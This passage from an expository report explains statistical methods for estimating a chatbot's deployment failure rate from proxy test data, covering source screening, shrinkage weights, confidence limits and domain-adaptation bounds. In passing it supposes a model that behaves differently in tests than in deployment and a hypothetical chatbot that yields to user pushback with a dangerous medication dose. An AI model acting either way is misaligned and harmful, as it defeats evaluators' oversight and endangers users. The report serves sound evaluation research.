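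### Choosing among several sources

An evaluator with several candidate sources can check which of them improve predictions on the target. *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Tian and Feng, 2021) presents a screen based on this idea, called Trans-GLM. Generalized linear models, which include ordinary and logistic regression, predict an outcome from a weighted sum of features, and the weights are called coefficients. For a chatbot, the outcome could be whether a response fails, and the features could include the topic and the length of the conversation. Tian and Feng measure the distance between source and target by adding up the absolute differences between their coefficients.

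They have in mind datasets with more features than cases, so they use the Lasso, a way of fitting a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. The screen works as follows:

1. Split the labelled target data at random into three equal parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit the Lasso to the other two. This is the target-only fit.
3. For each source, fit the Lasso again to the same two parts plus all the data from that source.
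4. Score every fit on the part set aside. The score is a *loss*, the average negative log-likelihood, which is high when the fit gave a low probability to what actually happened.
5. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, then average the three losses. Call the average L₀ for the target-only fit and Lₖ for the fit with source k.
6. Keep source k if Lₖ − L₀ ≤ C₀ × max(σ̂, 0.01), where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the three target-only losses and C₀ is a constant that the analyst chooses.

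The threshold lets in sources that predict slightly worse than the target data alone, since a small difference in loss could be chance. Trans-GLM then pools the sources it kept with the target data to get rough coefficients, and estimates a correction to them from the target data alone.

Tian and Feng prove that, under certain conditions, Trans-GLM keeps exactly the sources within some distance h of the target, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The samples must be large enough, and the target sample must grow with the logarithm of the number of sources, because each extra source is another chance for a fluke. The most demanding condition is a gap between good and bad sources. The good ones must be very close to the target, and each bad one must be so different that pooling it with the target data would shift the coefficients by at least a fixed amount that does not shrink as the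 samples grow. If even one source falls in between, the theorem does not apply. The theorem also guarantees that a suitable C₀ exists but does not give its value.

Tian and Feng's simulations have this gap. They generated a target dataset with 200 cases and 2,000 features, 20 of which affected the outcome, and ten sources of the same size. Trans-GLM did almost as well as a version that was given the good sources in advance. Pooling all ten sources did worse than using the target alone when few of them were good. But the bad sources were easy to recognise, because their outcomes depended almost entirely on different features from the target's. Tian and Feng also used the screen to predict which party won each county in the 2020 US presidential election, borrowing data from other states. It tended to link neighbouring states, which is plausible, but there was no independent record of which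 states were the right ones to use.

This kind of screen is much harder to apply when failures are rare. In the chatbot example there are no features, so each fit is a failure rate. Each third of the 400 live conversations would contain two or three failures, and the losses on the three parts would typically differ by about 0.05. Adding the 1% proxy would raise the average loss by less than 0.002, and adding the 0.5% proxy would raise it by about 0.01. With C₀ = 1, both would usually pass, so the screen would catch fewer bad proxies than the simple test did. Part of the problem is that Trans-GLM bases its threshold on the variation in a single fit's loss. The fits with and without the proxy are scored on the same conversations, so their losses rise and fall together, and the difference between them is much less noisy than either loss.

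*Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model* (Fu and Jiang, 2025) extends the method to linear regression on data whose features move together because of hidden common causes, as share prices move with the economy. These correlations can lead the Lasso to choose the wrong features. Fu and Jiang estimate the hidden factors in each dataset and remove their influence, then run the same three-part comparison. They prove that the chance of finding exactly the right sources approaches 1 as the samples grow. The theorem requires a gap between good and bad sources, which can shrink as the target sample grows. For any given sample, however, a moderately biased source can still fall inside the gap, in which case the theorem does not apply.

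### Weighting a source by how well it agrees

Instead of accepting or rejecting a source, an evaluator can reduce its weight as the evidence of bias grows. Oberst and colleagues propose a *plug-in estimator*, which uses the formula for the optimal weight but replaces the unknown Δ² with the squared difference between the two estimates. For independent samples, the weight on the proxy is

ω̂ = σ̂ₜ² / [(proxy estimate − target-only estimate)² + σ̂ₜ² + σ̂ₚ²]

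where σ̂ₜ and σ̂ₚ are the estimated standard errors. This is a cautious choice. Even if the proxy is unbiased, the two estimates will differ by chance, so the squared difference tends to exceed Δ² and the weight tends to be too low.

Suppose the 400 live conversations contain eight failures and the proxy estimate is 1%. The live estimate is 2%, the weight on the proxy is 0.33, and the combined estimate is 1.67%. With 12 live failures, the weight falls to 0.15 and the combined estimate is 2.69%. With five, the live estimate is 1.25%, the weight rises to 0.81, and the combined estimate is 1.05%. The method therefore gives this proxy the most weight when the live sample happens to be misleading in the same direction as the proxy.

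To compare methods, Oberst and colleagues plot what they call a *performance curve*. The horizontal axis is the unknown bias, and the vertical axis is the method's mean squared error divided by that of the target-only estimate, so a value above 1 means negative transfer. The curve shows how much the method gains from an unbiased source, how much it can lose, and the *bias threshold* at which it starts to do worse than the target-only estimate. These are points on the curves for the chatbot example:

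| True failure rate on the proxy | Bias in standard errors of the live estimate | Relative error, test-then-pool | Relative error, plug-in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1.5% | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1.0% | 1.4 | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| 0.5% | 2.1 | 1.47 | 1.11 |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

Test-then-pool is better when the proxy is perfect, and slightly better when the proxy is so mild that the test almost always rejects it. The plug-in weight is better in between, and its error in the table is at most 11% higher than the error from the live data alone. An evaluator who isn't sure that the proxy is close to perfect should probably prefer the plug-in weight.

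In the main simulation by Oberst and colleagues, each estimate was the average of n = 1,000 observations with a variance of 1, so its standard error was 1/√n, or about 0.03. The plug-in estimator beat the target-only estimate until the bias reached about 2/√n. Simple pooling of two equally precise samples stops helping at a smaller bias, about 1.4/√n. Almost all the methods did worst when the bias was between 3/√n and 5/√n, or three to five standard errors. This range comes earlier in the chatbot example, partly because the proxy sample is so large. The proxy estimate contains little noise, so a given bias is easier to detect, but the estimate also gets more weight when the evaluator fails to detect the bias.

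Oberst and colleagues compared the plug-in estimator with several earlier proposals, including:

- A testing method, which pools only if a test finds no difference. In their version the data also determined the significance level, and its worst error in the main simulation was about as low as the plug-in estimator's.
- A shrinkage method, which sets the weight to the target-only variance divided by the squared difference between the estimates. When the two estimates happen to agree closely, this weight can become enormous. Without a cap of 1 on the weight, the method never beat the target-only estimate at any bias in their illustration.
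- An adaptive weighting method, which uses the plug-in formula but shrinks the squared difference before putting it in the denominator. This gives the proxy more weight. The method gains more when the bias is close to zero and can lose much more when the bias is larger.

They varied the sample size, the variances and the correlation between the two estimates. With the settings they chose for each method, the plug-in estimator had the highest bias threshold in every case. Some other methods had a lower best-case or worst-case error, but none had both. They were testing their own proposal, and in the main comparison they gave some of the other methods a single fixed setting. With other settings, anchored thresholding tolerated slightly more bias than the plug-in estimator.

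They also prove that if the samples are independent and the standard errors are known, the plug-in estimator's mean squared error is never more than 2.25 times that of the target-only estimate, whatever the bias. For the chatbot, the typical error would be at most 1.05 points, compared with 0.70 for the target-only estimate. The evaluator has to accept some risk of a larger error, because no method is more accurate than the target-only estimate of a single rate at every possible bias.

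They advise simulating the performance curve before borrowing, using data that resembles the real problem. Their example, based on SPRINT, a trial of two blood pressure targets, uses 9,361 simulated trial patients and 100,000 simulated patients from ordinary medical records. In the records, patients with a history of kidney disease were more likely to receive the intensive treatment, and the analyst didn't know who had this history. The plug-in estimator helped when the disease raised the odds of intensive treatment by a factor of less than about 2.7. A researcher can then ask doctors whether a stronger effect is plausible. An evaluator could similarly ask how mild a proxy would have to be before borrowing did harm, and whether past models have shown differences that large.

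### Several failure rates at once

The prospects are better for an evaluator who wants to estimate several rates and cares about the total error. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, study treatment effects in several subgroups of patients. They pull all the experimental estimates towards those from a larger but possibly biased dataset, using one common weight:

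weight = total variance of the target-only estimates / total squared difference between the two sets of estimates

Both totals weight each subgroup by its importance. If no subgroup contributes more than a quarter of the total variance, the combined estimates have a lower expected total error than the experimental ones, however biased the larger dataset is. The total of several differences is a more reliable guide to the bias than any one of them.

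An evaluator could try this with failure rates in different categories of harm, but the condition can fail if one category has a much higher failure rate than the others. Suppose one category has a failure rate of 2% and nine others have rates of 0.1%, with equal samples and equal importance. The first category contributes more than two thirds of the variance, so the condition fails. The result also assumes that the target-only estimates follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when a category has few failures. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for the most dangerous category could still get worse.

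## What can no screening method guarantee?

Every screen and weighting rule described so far does worse than the live data alone at some level of proxy bias. Better design can't remove this weakness, because correcting a proxy requires estimating its bias, which is at least as hard as estimating the failure rate.

Chen and colleagues point out that combining live data with a corrected proxy doesn't improve the estimate if the correction is just the difference between the two results. Suppose 400 live conversations give a failure rate of 2% and a large proxy gives 1%. The estimated bias is −1 point, and subtracting it from the proxy's 1% gives 2%, the same as the live estimate. Any weighted average of the two is therefore also 2%. For independent samples, the variance of the estimated bias is σₜ² + σₚ², the sum of the variances of the live and proxy estimates, so even an infinitely large proxy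 sample can't reduce it below σₜ².

A cleverer estimate of the bias would help at some levels of bias but not at every level. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% on the proxy and could be anything in deployment. The proxy results would look the same whether the deployment rate was 0.5% or 5%, so they can't help distinguish the two. Any rule that uses them is in effect estimating the deployment rate from 400 live conversations and some irrelevant noise. By a standard result in statistics, no such rule has a lower mean squared error than the plain sample proportion at every possible true rate. A rule that leans towards 1% has a lower error if the deployment rate is near 1% and a higher error if it is far away. Any performance curve, which shows a rule's error relative to that of the sample proportion, must therefore rise above 1 somewhere if it dips below 1 elsewhere.

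### What a limit on the bias is worth

An evaluator can do better with information from outside the two samples, such as a good reason to think that the bias is small. Chen and colleagues worked out how much this is worth for medical researchers who combine a randomised trial with a larger set of patient records. They suppose that the researcher knows only that the bias is no larger than some limit B, and look for the method with the smallest error in the worst case. This smallest worst-case error is called the *minimax* error. As a mean squared error, it is roughly

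σₜ²σₚ² / (σₜ² + σₚ²) + min(σₜ², B²)

The left-hand term is the variance left after optimally pooling two unbiased estimates. The right-hand term is the error added by not knowing the bias. It stops growing once B reaches σₜ, which equals σ/√n for n live observations with standard deviation σ. Pooling achieves the minimax error when B is below σₜ, and ignoring the proxy achieves it when B is above σₜ. "Roughly" means up to a constant factor, and the proof that no method can do better assumes normally distributed outcomes.

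In the chatbot example, σₜ is 0.70 percentage points. An evaluator who knew that the bias was at most 0.2 points could pool the 10,000 proxy conversations and keep the typical error below about 0.25 points. If the known limit were 0.7 points or more, the worst-case error would be about as large as without the proxy.

Chen and colleagues also propose a method for researchers who don't know any limit, called *anchored thresholding*. In the terms used here, it works as follows:

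1. Subtract the target-only estimate from the proxy estimate to get the apparent bias.
2. Move the apparent bias towards zero by λ standard errors of that difference, stopping at zero. The result is the smallest bias that is plausible given the data.
3. Subtract this smaller bias from the proxy estimate.
4. Pool the corrected proxy with the live data, using the weights that would be best if the proxy were unbiased.

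They compare the method's error with that of an "oracle", a method that knows the limit on the bias. They prove that if λ grows with the square root of the logarithm of the smaller sample's size, the error exceeds the oracle's by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. In one set of their simulations, each trial had about 250 patients and each set of records had 10,000. A hidden characteristic made some patients in the records more likely to get the treatment. The table gives mean squared errors as multiples of the oracle's.

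| Strength of the hidden influence | Trial only | Records only | Anchored thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 20.9 | 2.3 |

The method had about an eighth of the trial's error when the records were unbiased, but more than twice the trial's error when they were badly biased. This penalty remains however large the bias grows, because the correction always stops λ standard errors short of the apparent bias. With λ at about 1.2, as in these simulations, the mean squared error should level off at about 1 + λ² times the trial's, or about 2.4 times.

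For the chatbot, the same choice of λ would shrink the apparent bias by about 0.87 points. With eight live failures and a proxy rate of 1%, the apparent bias shrinks from −1 point to −0.13, and the final estimate is 1.15%. The true rate is 2%, so most of the proxy's error remains. With 12 live failures, the final estimate is 1.96%.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on ten drug trials that other researchers had matched with insurance records. Each combined estimate fell inside its trial's 95% confidence interval. This is weak evidence, because it would have happened however misleading the records were. With the λ they chose, the method can move the trial's estimate by at most about 1.6 standard errors, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 in each direction.

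### Why agreement can't justify a narrower interval

When making a single best guess, an evaluator can gain a lot from a good proxy and lose only a limited amount from a bad one. Chen and colleagues prove that this isn't possible for confidence intervals.

If the evaluator knows that the bias is at most B, they can pool the proxy and live data and extend the interval by B at each end. When B is small, this interval is shorter than the one from the live data alone. An evaluator who can rule out only large biases can't safely report a short interval just because the data suggest that the bias is small. Any interval that keeps its promised coverage for every bias up to B must have an average length of at least roughly the pooled standard error plus the smaller of B and σₜ, the standard error from the live data alone, even if the actual bias is zero. Even with an excellent proxy, the interval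 can therefore be longer than necessary by a factor of up to about the square root of the ratio of the sample sizes, which is 5 for 10,000 proxy and 400 live conversations.

A small live sample will sometimes agree with a bad proxy by luck. Suppose the proxy failure rate is 1% and four of 400 live conversations fail, so the two rates match exactly. If the true deployment rate were 2%, a sample of that size would still contain four or fewer failures about 10% of the time. An evaluator who reported a narrow interval around 1% in all those cases would miss the true rate more often than the 5% a 95% interval allows.

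Screening the proxy beforehand doesn't solve the problem. The one-sided 5% test accepts this proxy about 59% of the time, and the pooled interval then misses the true rate. As a result, the "95%" interval from test-then-pool contains the true rate only about 40% of the time.

This matters most when an evaluator has to state an upper limit on a failure rate. With eight failures in 400 live conversations, the 95% upper limit is about 3.6%. If the bias could be anything, no method can use the proxy to lower that limit and still guarantee 95% coverage. The evaluator can instead assume a limit on the bias. If the proxy has 100 failures in 10,000 conversations, its upper limit is about 1.2%. Assuming that the failure rate in deployment is at most 0.5 percentage points higher gives an upper limit of 1.7%, which is much more reassuring but too low in this example. Assuming 1.5 points gives 2.7%.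 Most of the difference between these limits comes from the assumption, so a safety report that uses such a limit should state the assumption next to it and explain where it came from.

### The same problem in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have reached a similar conclusion about tests. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, consider a cancer drug that researchers have tried in adults and want to test in 40 children. The drug is of no interest if only 20% of children respond. To keep the chance of a false positive below 5%, the researchers can declare the drug effective only if at least 13 children respond.

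In the adult trial, 12 of 40 patients responded. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues added this result to the analysis in several ways without changing the nominal standard of evidence. The table shows the number of responders each analysis required and the resulting error rates, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Use of the adult trial | Responders needed | Chance of a false positive | Chance of success if 30% of children respond |
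|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 4% | 42% |
| Fixed half weight, or either of two Bayesian models that adjust to the data | 12 | 9% | 56% |
| Weight chosen by fit with the children's data, or test-then-pool | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Borrowing from the adult trial makes the new trial seem more powerful only because it lowers the number of responders required from 13 to 11. A researcher could get exactly the same error rates without the adult data by simply requiring 11. When Kopp-Schneider and colleagues tightened each method until its false positive rate was below 5% again, every method in the table went back to requiring 13.

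The proof starts from the fact that the adult results are fixed before the children's trial begins, so any method of borrowing amounts to a list of the results in children that will count as success. For many common trial designs, statisticians know the best possible list for a given false positive rate, which they call the *uniformly most powerful* test. Borrowing can at best reproduce that list. The paper gives the extreme example of a method that uses a larger adult trial only when the response rates match exactly. After adjustment for false positives, this method would lead to approval if 12 children responded but not if 13, 14 or 15 did.

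A safety evaluation has the same structure if it is meant to show that a failure rate is below some threshold. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 400 live conversations and wants at most a 5% chance of passing it if its true failure rate is 3% or more. The developer can then allow up to six failures. After a reassuring proxy result, the developer might allow eight. This would raise the chance of passing a chatbot with a true rate of 1.5% from about 61% to 85%, but also the chance of passing one with a true rate of 3% from about 4% to 15%.

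Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think researchers should give up strict control of false positives when they have relevant outside data to borrow, since how serious each kind of error is varies from trial to trial. The planners of TIGRIS, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, do this openly. In *Bayesian methods* (2023), they acknowledge that using favourable results from an earlier trial gives them more than a 5% chance of finding a benefit if none exists. They reject the suggestion of a stricter threshold because it would cancel the power gained by borrowing.

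### How much extra error to allow

If borrowing data from earlier trials means accepting more false positives, researchers need a way to decide how many. False positives are a worse problem in trials that borrow only control patients. If the new control patients do better than the earlier ones, the difference looks like an effect of the drug, and the false positive rate can approach 100%.

In *Principled Type I Error Rate Inflation in Two-Arm Clinical Trial Designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) propose setting upper and lower limits on the significance level in advance. The researcher uses the new control group's data to calculate the significance level at which an ordinary test would reach the same decision as an analysis that fully borrows the outside data. If this level is between the two limits, the researcher uses it, and otherwise uses the nearer limit. The upper limit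 caps the false positive rate, and the lower limit caps the loss of power. In their simulations, the usual level was 2.5% and the limits were 1% and 7.5%. The upper limit has to be higher than the usual level, because otherwise the method could only make the test stricter and lose power. A variant gradually discards the outside data as the two control groups diverge.

The proposed method lost less power, relative to the best possible test, than two established methods when all three were adjusted to have the same maximum false positive rate. When error rates were averaged over the control outcomes that the earlier data made likely, full borrowing kept the false positive rate at 2.5% and still increased power. The gain is therefore real if the earlier data is a good guide, and the limits are a safeguard in case it isn't.

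Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, question how Calderazzo and colleagues calculate the false positive rate. The calculation fixes both the true average outcome for control patients and the earlier trial's result, and lets only the new data vary. But the model behind it assumes that both control groups have the same true average, so the earlier result can be far from that average only by chance. Friede and Röver argue that a researcher who worries about a real difference between the groups should include it in the model, for instance by giving the earlier patients their own average and stating how similar the two averages are likely to be. They find it odd to deal with a doubtful assumption by "tinkering with decision thresholds".

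The objection is reasonable as a point about modelling, but in safety evaluations the supposedly artificial calculation answers a practical question. The evaluator already has the proxy results when the live data arrive, and wants to know what will happen if deployment turns out to be quite different from the proxy. The two sides mostly disagree about where to put the assumption, since Friede and Röver's alternative also requires one about how different the two settings could be, and a single proxy with a small live sample provides little evidence about that.

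### When good sources are outnumbered

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, show that comparing many proxies with each other can fail to identify the good ones, even in conditions that look favourable. They study programs that learn to sort cases into two classes, such as harmful and harmless responses, from many sources that each supply a few labelled examples. They assume that the same sorting rule is best for every source and for the target, so no source would mislead a learner that had unlimited data from it.

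The sources differ only in how much they reveal about the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with a *transfer exponent*, ρ. The *excess error* of a rule is how much more often it errs than the best rule does. A source has transfer exponent ρ if, for every rule,

excess error on the target ≤ C × (excess error on the source)^(1/ρ)

where C is a constant. If ρ is 1, a rule that does well on the source will do about equally well on the target. If ρ is large, a rule can be almost perfect on the source and still be poor on the target.

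According to the theorem, with enough sources, no learner given only the data can guarantee faster improvement than the target examples alone would give. Without target examples, the guaranteed error doesn't shrink as sources are added. But a learner also given a ranking of the sources from most to least informative can get the error as low as desired.

Suppose 1,010 people each label two examples of a borderline kind of response as harmful or harmless. Ten are experts who always answer correctly, and the other 1,000 are guessing. About 250 of the guessers will be right twice and about 250 will be wrong twice, but chance will typically make these groups differ by about 22. Even with the ten experts added, the larger group is right only about two thirds of the time, although anyone who knew which ten were the experts would have the answer immediately.

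With 20 labels from each person, the experts would be easy to find, since a guesser would give the same answer 20 times in a row only about twice in a million attempts. The original theorem requires each source to be very small, with fewer than 2/β − 1 examples. The noise parameter β runs from 0 (no limit on how noisy the labels are) to 1 (little noise). If β is 0.5, each source can have at most two examples.

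*When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, January 2026) removed this restriction. In its version, the good sources are noisy too, so they no longer stand out, and the result holds however many examples each source has. But the proof needs at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) sources with n examples each. For β = 0.5 and ten examples per source, that is ten billion sources, of which only about one in 2,000 would be good. Hanneke and Xu acknowledge that numbers like this are hardly realistic.

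The theorem's proofs use astronomical numbers of sources, so they don't show that comparing a dozen test suites must fail. Under the same assumptions, pooling all the data is close to optimal when there are few sources relative to the data in each, or when the labels have little noise. A learner can also succeed if a fixed share of the sources are good, however many there are. Nobody knows what happens between these cases and the numbers in the proofs. For safety tests, the more doubtful assumption is that one rule is best everywhere. If a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment, a rule that predicts its failures in tests may be wrong in deployment, and pooling is no longer guaranteed to be close to optimal.

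For an evaluator, the most useful of these results is probably how much it helps to rank sources by how informative they are. The ranking doesn't have to be perfect, since swapping two about equally informative sources does little harm. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of conditions that drift over time, where newer data is usually closer to the target.

### Methods that provably avoid negative transfer

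Some researchers have proved that their methods prevent negative transfer, which seems to contradict all this. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, present a method called REFINE for reusing a neural network trained on a source. They freeze the network and use its internal features, f(x), as a description of each input x. They then train a second, smaller network, h(x), on the target data and combine the two:

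prediction = v · f(x) + u × h(x)

where the learner chooses the weights v and u from the target data. If the borrowed features are useless, the new network can learn the task from the raw input. If they are good, it only has to learn what they miss.

Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of labelled target examples grows, REFINE's error shrinks at least as fast as that of a network trained from scratch, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the true relationship between inputs and outcomes is smooth, and it compares only how fast the errors shrink. If one method's error were always twice the other's, both errors would shrink at the same rate, so negative transfer is still possible on any particular dataset.

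The experiments on REFINE include a case of negative transfer. When transferring from photos in 100 categories to photos in ten, REFINE classified 54.4% of the target photos correctly, compared with 56.6% without transfer. But it did better than no transfer in the other six comparisons between naturally different datasets, and it avoided severe losses in accuracy. In another experiment, which randomly changed 80% of the source labels, a standard method that retrains only the last layer fell to 19.5%, while REFINE scored 56.6%, the same as without transfer.

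All of this is consistent with the theorems about bias. The plug-in weight from the previous section has a comparable guarantee for a single failure rate, since its error can exceed that of the live data by only a limited factor. REFINE is also consistent with the results on many sources, because a learner can always match the target data's rate by ignoring every source. Those results do rule out an automatic way to gain from the good sources. REFINE's proof of a faster rate has a similar limitation, since it requires the analyst to match the size of the new network to how much the borrowed features miss, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

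REFINE also makes predictions without giving a valid upper limit on how often a model will fail, and its guarantee depends entirely on labelled examples from the target. A developer with thousands of labelled conversations from deployment could use it to build a better detector of failures, but before release the developer would have no such conversations to train the second network on.

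## Can closeness to deployment be judged before deployment outcomes exist?

Nearly every check in the last two sections needs labelled responses from the new model in deployment, and these may not exist before release. The developer will usually have other evidence, such as the prompts people are sending to its current model, the test scores and live failure rates of earlier models, and detailed knowledge of how it built each test. None of this measures the proxy bias Δ, but some of it can show that a proxy is a poor guide.

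### Comparing the inputs

The prompts users send to the current model are a reasonable stand-in for those the new model will receive. An evaluator can compare them with the prompts in a test suite without knowing how the new model would respond to either. In a *two-sample test*, the evaluator measures a difference between the two sets, such as the difference in average length, and checks how often one that large would appear if both sets came from the same distribution. The evaluator can do this by shuffling the prompts between the two sets thousands of times and recalculating the difference each time.

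The result depends heavily on the number of prompts. Suppose 5.5% of test prompts and 5.0% of deployment prompts are in Spanish, with 100,000 prompts in each set. The difference is about five standard errors, so the statistical test will reject the proxy. But if the model fails on 3% of Spanish prompts and 1% of others, the extra Spanish prompts change the overall failure rate by only 0.01 percentage points. With 200 prompts in each set, the statistical test could miss a far more serious difference.

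A *distance* measures how much two sets of data differ. The earth mover's distance, for example, is the least change needed to turn one set into the other. For text, the evaluator would first use a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, so the distance reflects only differences that appear in those numbers.

An evaluator can also train a classifier to guess whether a prompt came from the test or from deployment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show how to turn its mistakes into a distance:

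d = 2 × [1 − (share of test prompts misclassified + share of deployment prompts misclassified)]

The formula uses the best classifier of a chosen type. If it can only guess, it gets half of each set wrong and d is 0. If it makes no mistakes, d is 2. (The next section covers OpenAI's attempts to tell simulated conversations from real ones.)

A large distance between test and deployment prompts can be harmless. If the test prompts contain no typing errors, a classifier might distinguish them from deployment prompts almost perfectly, even if typing errors have no effect on how often the model fails. Leaving a whole kind of request out of the test is more serious. Suppose 5% of deployment conversations involve medical scans and the test suite has none. Even if the failure rate on all other requests is known to be exactly 1%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%.

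### The term that unlabelled data cannot measure

Ben-David and Blitzer's group used this kind of distance to limit how badly a classifier trained on a source can do on a target. If h is a classifier and ε(h) is its error rate, then

ε(h) on the target ≤ ε(h) on the source + ½d + λ

In words, the target error is at most the source error, plus half the distance between the two sets of inputs, plus a term called λ. The distance here counts only differences that could matter to the type of classifier in question. It measures how much more often one set of inputs than the other falls where two such classifiers would disagree. The last term is

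λ = the smallest possible value of [ε(h) on the source + ε(h) on the target]

where the same classifier h must be used for both. If no classifier does well in both places, λ is large.

The bound also applies to failure rates. A classifier that predicts "no failure" for every prompt is wrong exactly when the model fails, so its error rates on the proxy and in deployment are the model's failure rates. The evaluator can measure the proxy rate by running the test, and can estimate d from unlabelled prompts. But calculating λ requires knowing where the model fails in deployment, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

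Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on the opening prompts of real conversations, so that the recorded inputs match deployment exactly. One prompt in ten is about medication. In the test, each conversation ends after the chatbot's first reply. In deployment, people who don't like the answer push back, and the chatbot sometimes gives in and recommends a dangerous dose.

| Opening prompt | Share of prompts, test and deployment | Conversations with a dangerous dose, test | Conversations with a dangerous dose, deployment |
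|---|---|---|---|
| About medication | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| About anything else | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| All prompts | 100% | 0.2% | 2% |

The failure rate is ten times higher in deployment, but every comparison of opening prompts would show a perfect match. The best single classifier predicts "no failure" in both settings, so λ is 0.2% + 2% = 2.2%, and the bound gives a correct upper limit of 2.4% on the deployment failure rate. An evaluator who assumed that the chatbot behaves the same way in both settings would calculate λ as 0.4% and the upper limit as 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate. Comparing whole conversations would reveal the pushback, but the later turns depend on the new model's replies, so they don't exist before release.

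Ben-David and colleagues expect the difference in labels to be small in practice, which is reasonable for their examples, since a word is usually the same part of speech in a news story as in a medical paper. But in a safety evaluation, the main uncertainty is whether the model behaves the same way in both settings. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with a term based directly on how much the correct labels for the same input differ between source and target. In the medication example, the average difference is 1.8 percentage points, equal to the proxy bias. The new term makes the problem clearer, but the evaluator still can't measure this difference without deployment outcomes.

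For rare failures, the bound would be too loose to use even if λ were zero. If the best classifier could identify the source of 51% of prompts in each set, ½d would be two percentage points, as large as the failure rate in the example. Estimating d from a sample adds another term to the bound. With 10,000 prompts from each setting and linear rules that use only nine features of a prompt, this term is about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence.

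*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm without labelled target data (here, deployment outcomes) can guarantee success just because the source and target inputs are close and the same input always has the same label. In one of its examples, source and target points alternate along a line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. No simple cut-off separates the two sets, so the measured distance between them is tiny. No point appears in both sets, so the data are consistent with the assumption that the same input always has the same label. But the best rule for the source is wrong about nearly every target point. Similarly, two long conversations seldom match word for word, so the data can't show whether identical conversations would have the same chance of failure in testing and deployment.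 The paper also shows that reweighting the source data to resemble the target can make the results worse.

Some methods instead use a model's own behaviour on unlabelled inputs, such as how confident it is or how often it agrees with another model. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods of this kind on image classifiers. Within each of seven image categories, five methods ranked performance fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. But the methods it tested failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations, where a misleading cue, such as a photo's background, usually went with the right answer.

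### The record of earlier models

If a developer can fit a line to the test scores and deployment failure rates of earlier models, it can use that line to predict a new model's failure rate from its test score. This works even when the test is badly biased, provided the new model falls near the same line.

Work on image classifiers gave researchers some reason to expect lines like this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on a shifted version. After rescaling both accuracies to stretch out values near 0% and 100%, they often found an almost perfectly straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

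| Original data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten categories | Newly collected photos in the same categories | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large set of web photos | A new set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
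| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines did not follow the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal, so an evaluator has to know how several models did in deployment before drawing the line. The wildlife results also suggest that a new way of training can put models on a different line from earlier models.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions too. They trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals, then tested them on samples from another. The hospitals stained and imaged their samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals had between 50% and 95% accuracy at the new one, and 50% is no better than guessing.

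Models that are more accurate on the original kind of data can even be less accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. They found this reversal when they also corrupted many of the labels and trained the models to memorise every label. The two accuracies were still positively related if the labels were clean or the models had not memorised them. In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, more training data improved accuracy on the original data but lowered it on the shifted data.

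A line that fits the whole target well can also fit part of it badly. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of standard shifted datasets on which the relation reversed, some containing more than half the data. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays, where some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high. The researchers used the labels to find these subsets, so their results don't show that a randomly chosen group would behave this way. But a developer who cares about one kind of user or harm shouldn't rely on a line fitted to the overall rate.

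Language models have given less regular results. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained OPT and OLMo2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested each model on seven other datasets at many points during training. After they removed the effect of accuracy on the original task, doing better on one of these datasets sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, and the direction could differ between models for the same two datasets. This is a harder test than Miller's because it removes the general improvement that produces much of the line.

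### Do safety tests agree with each other?

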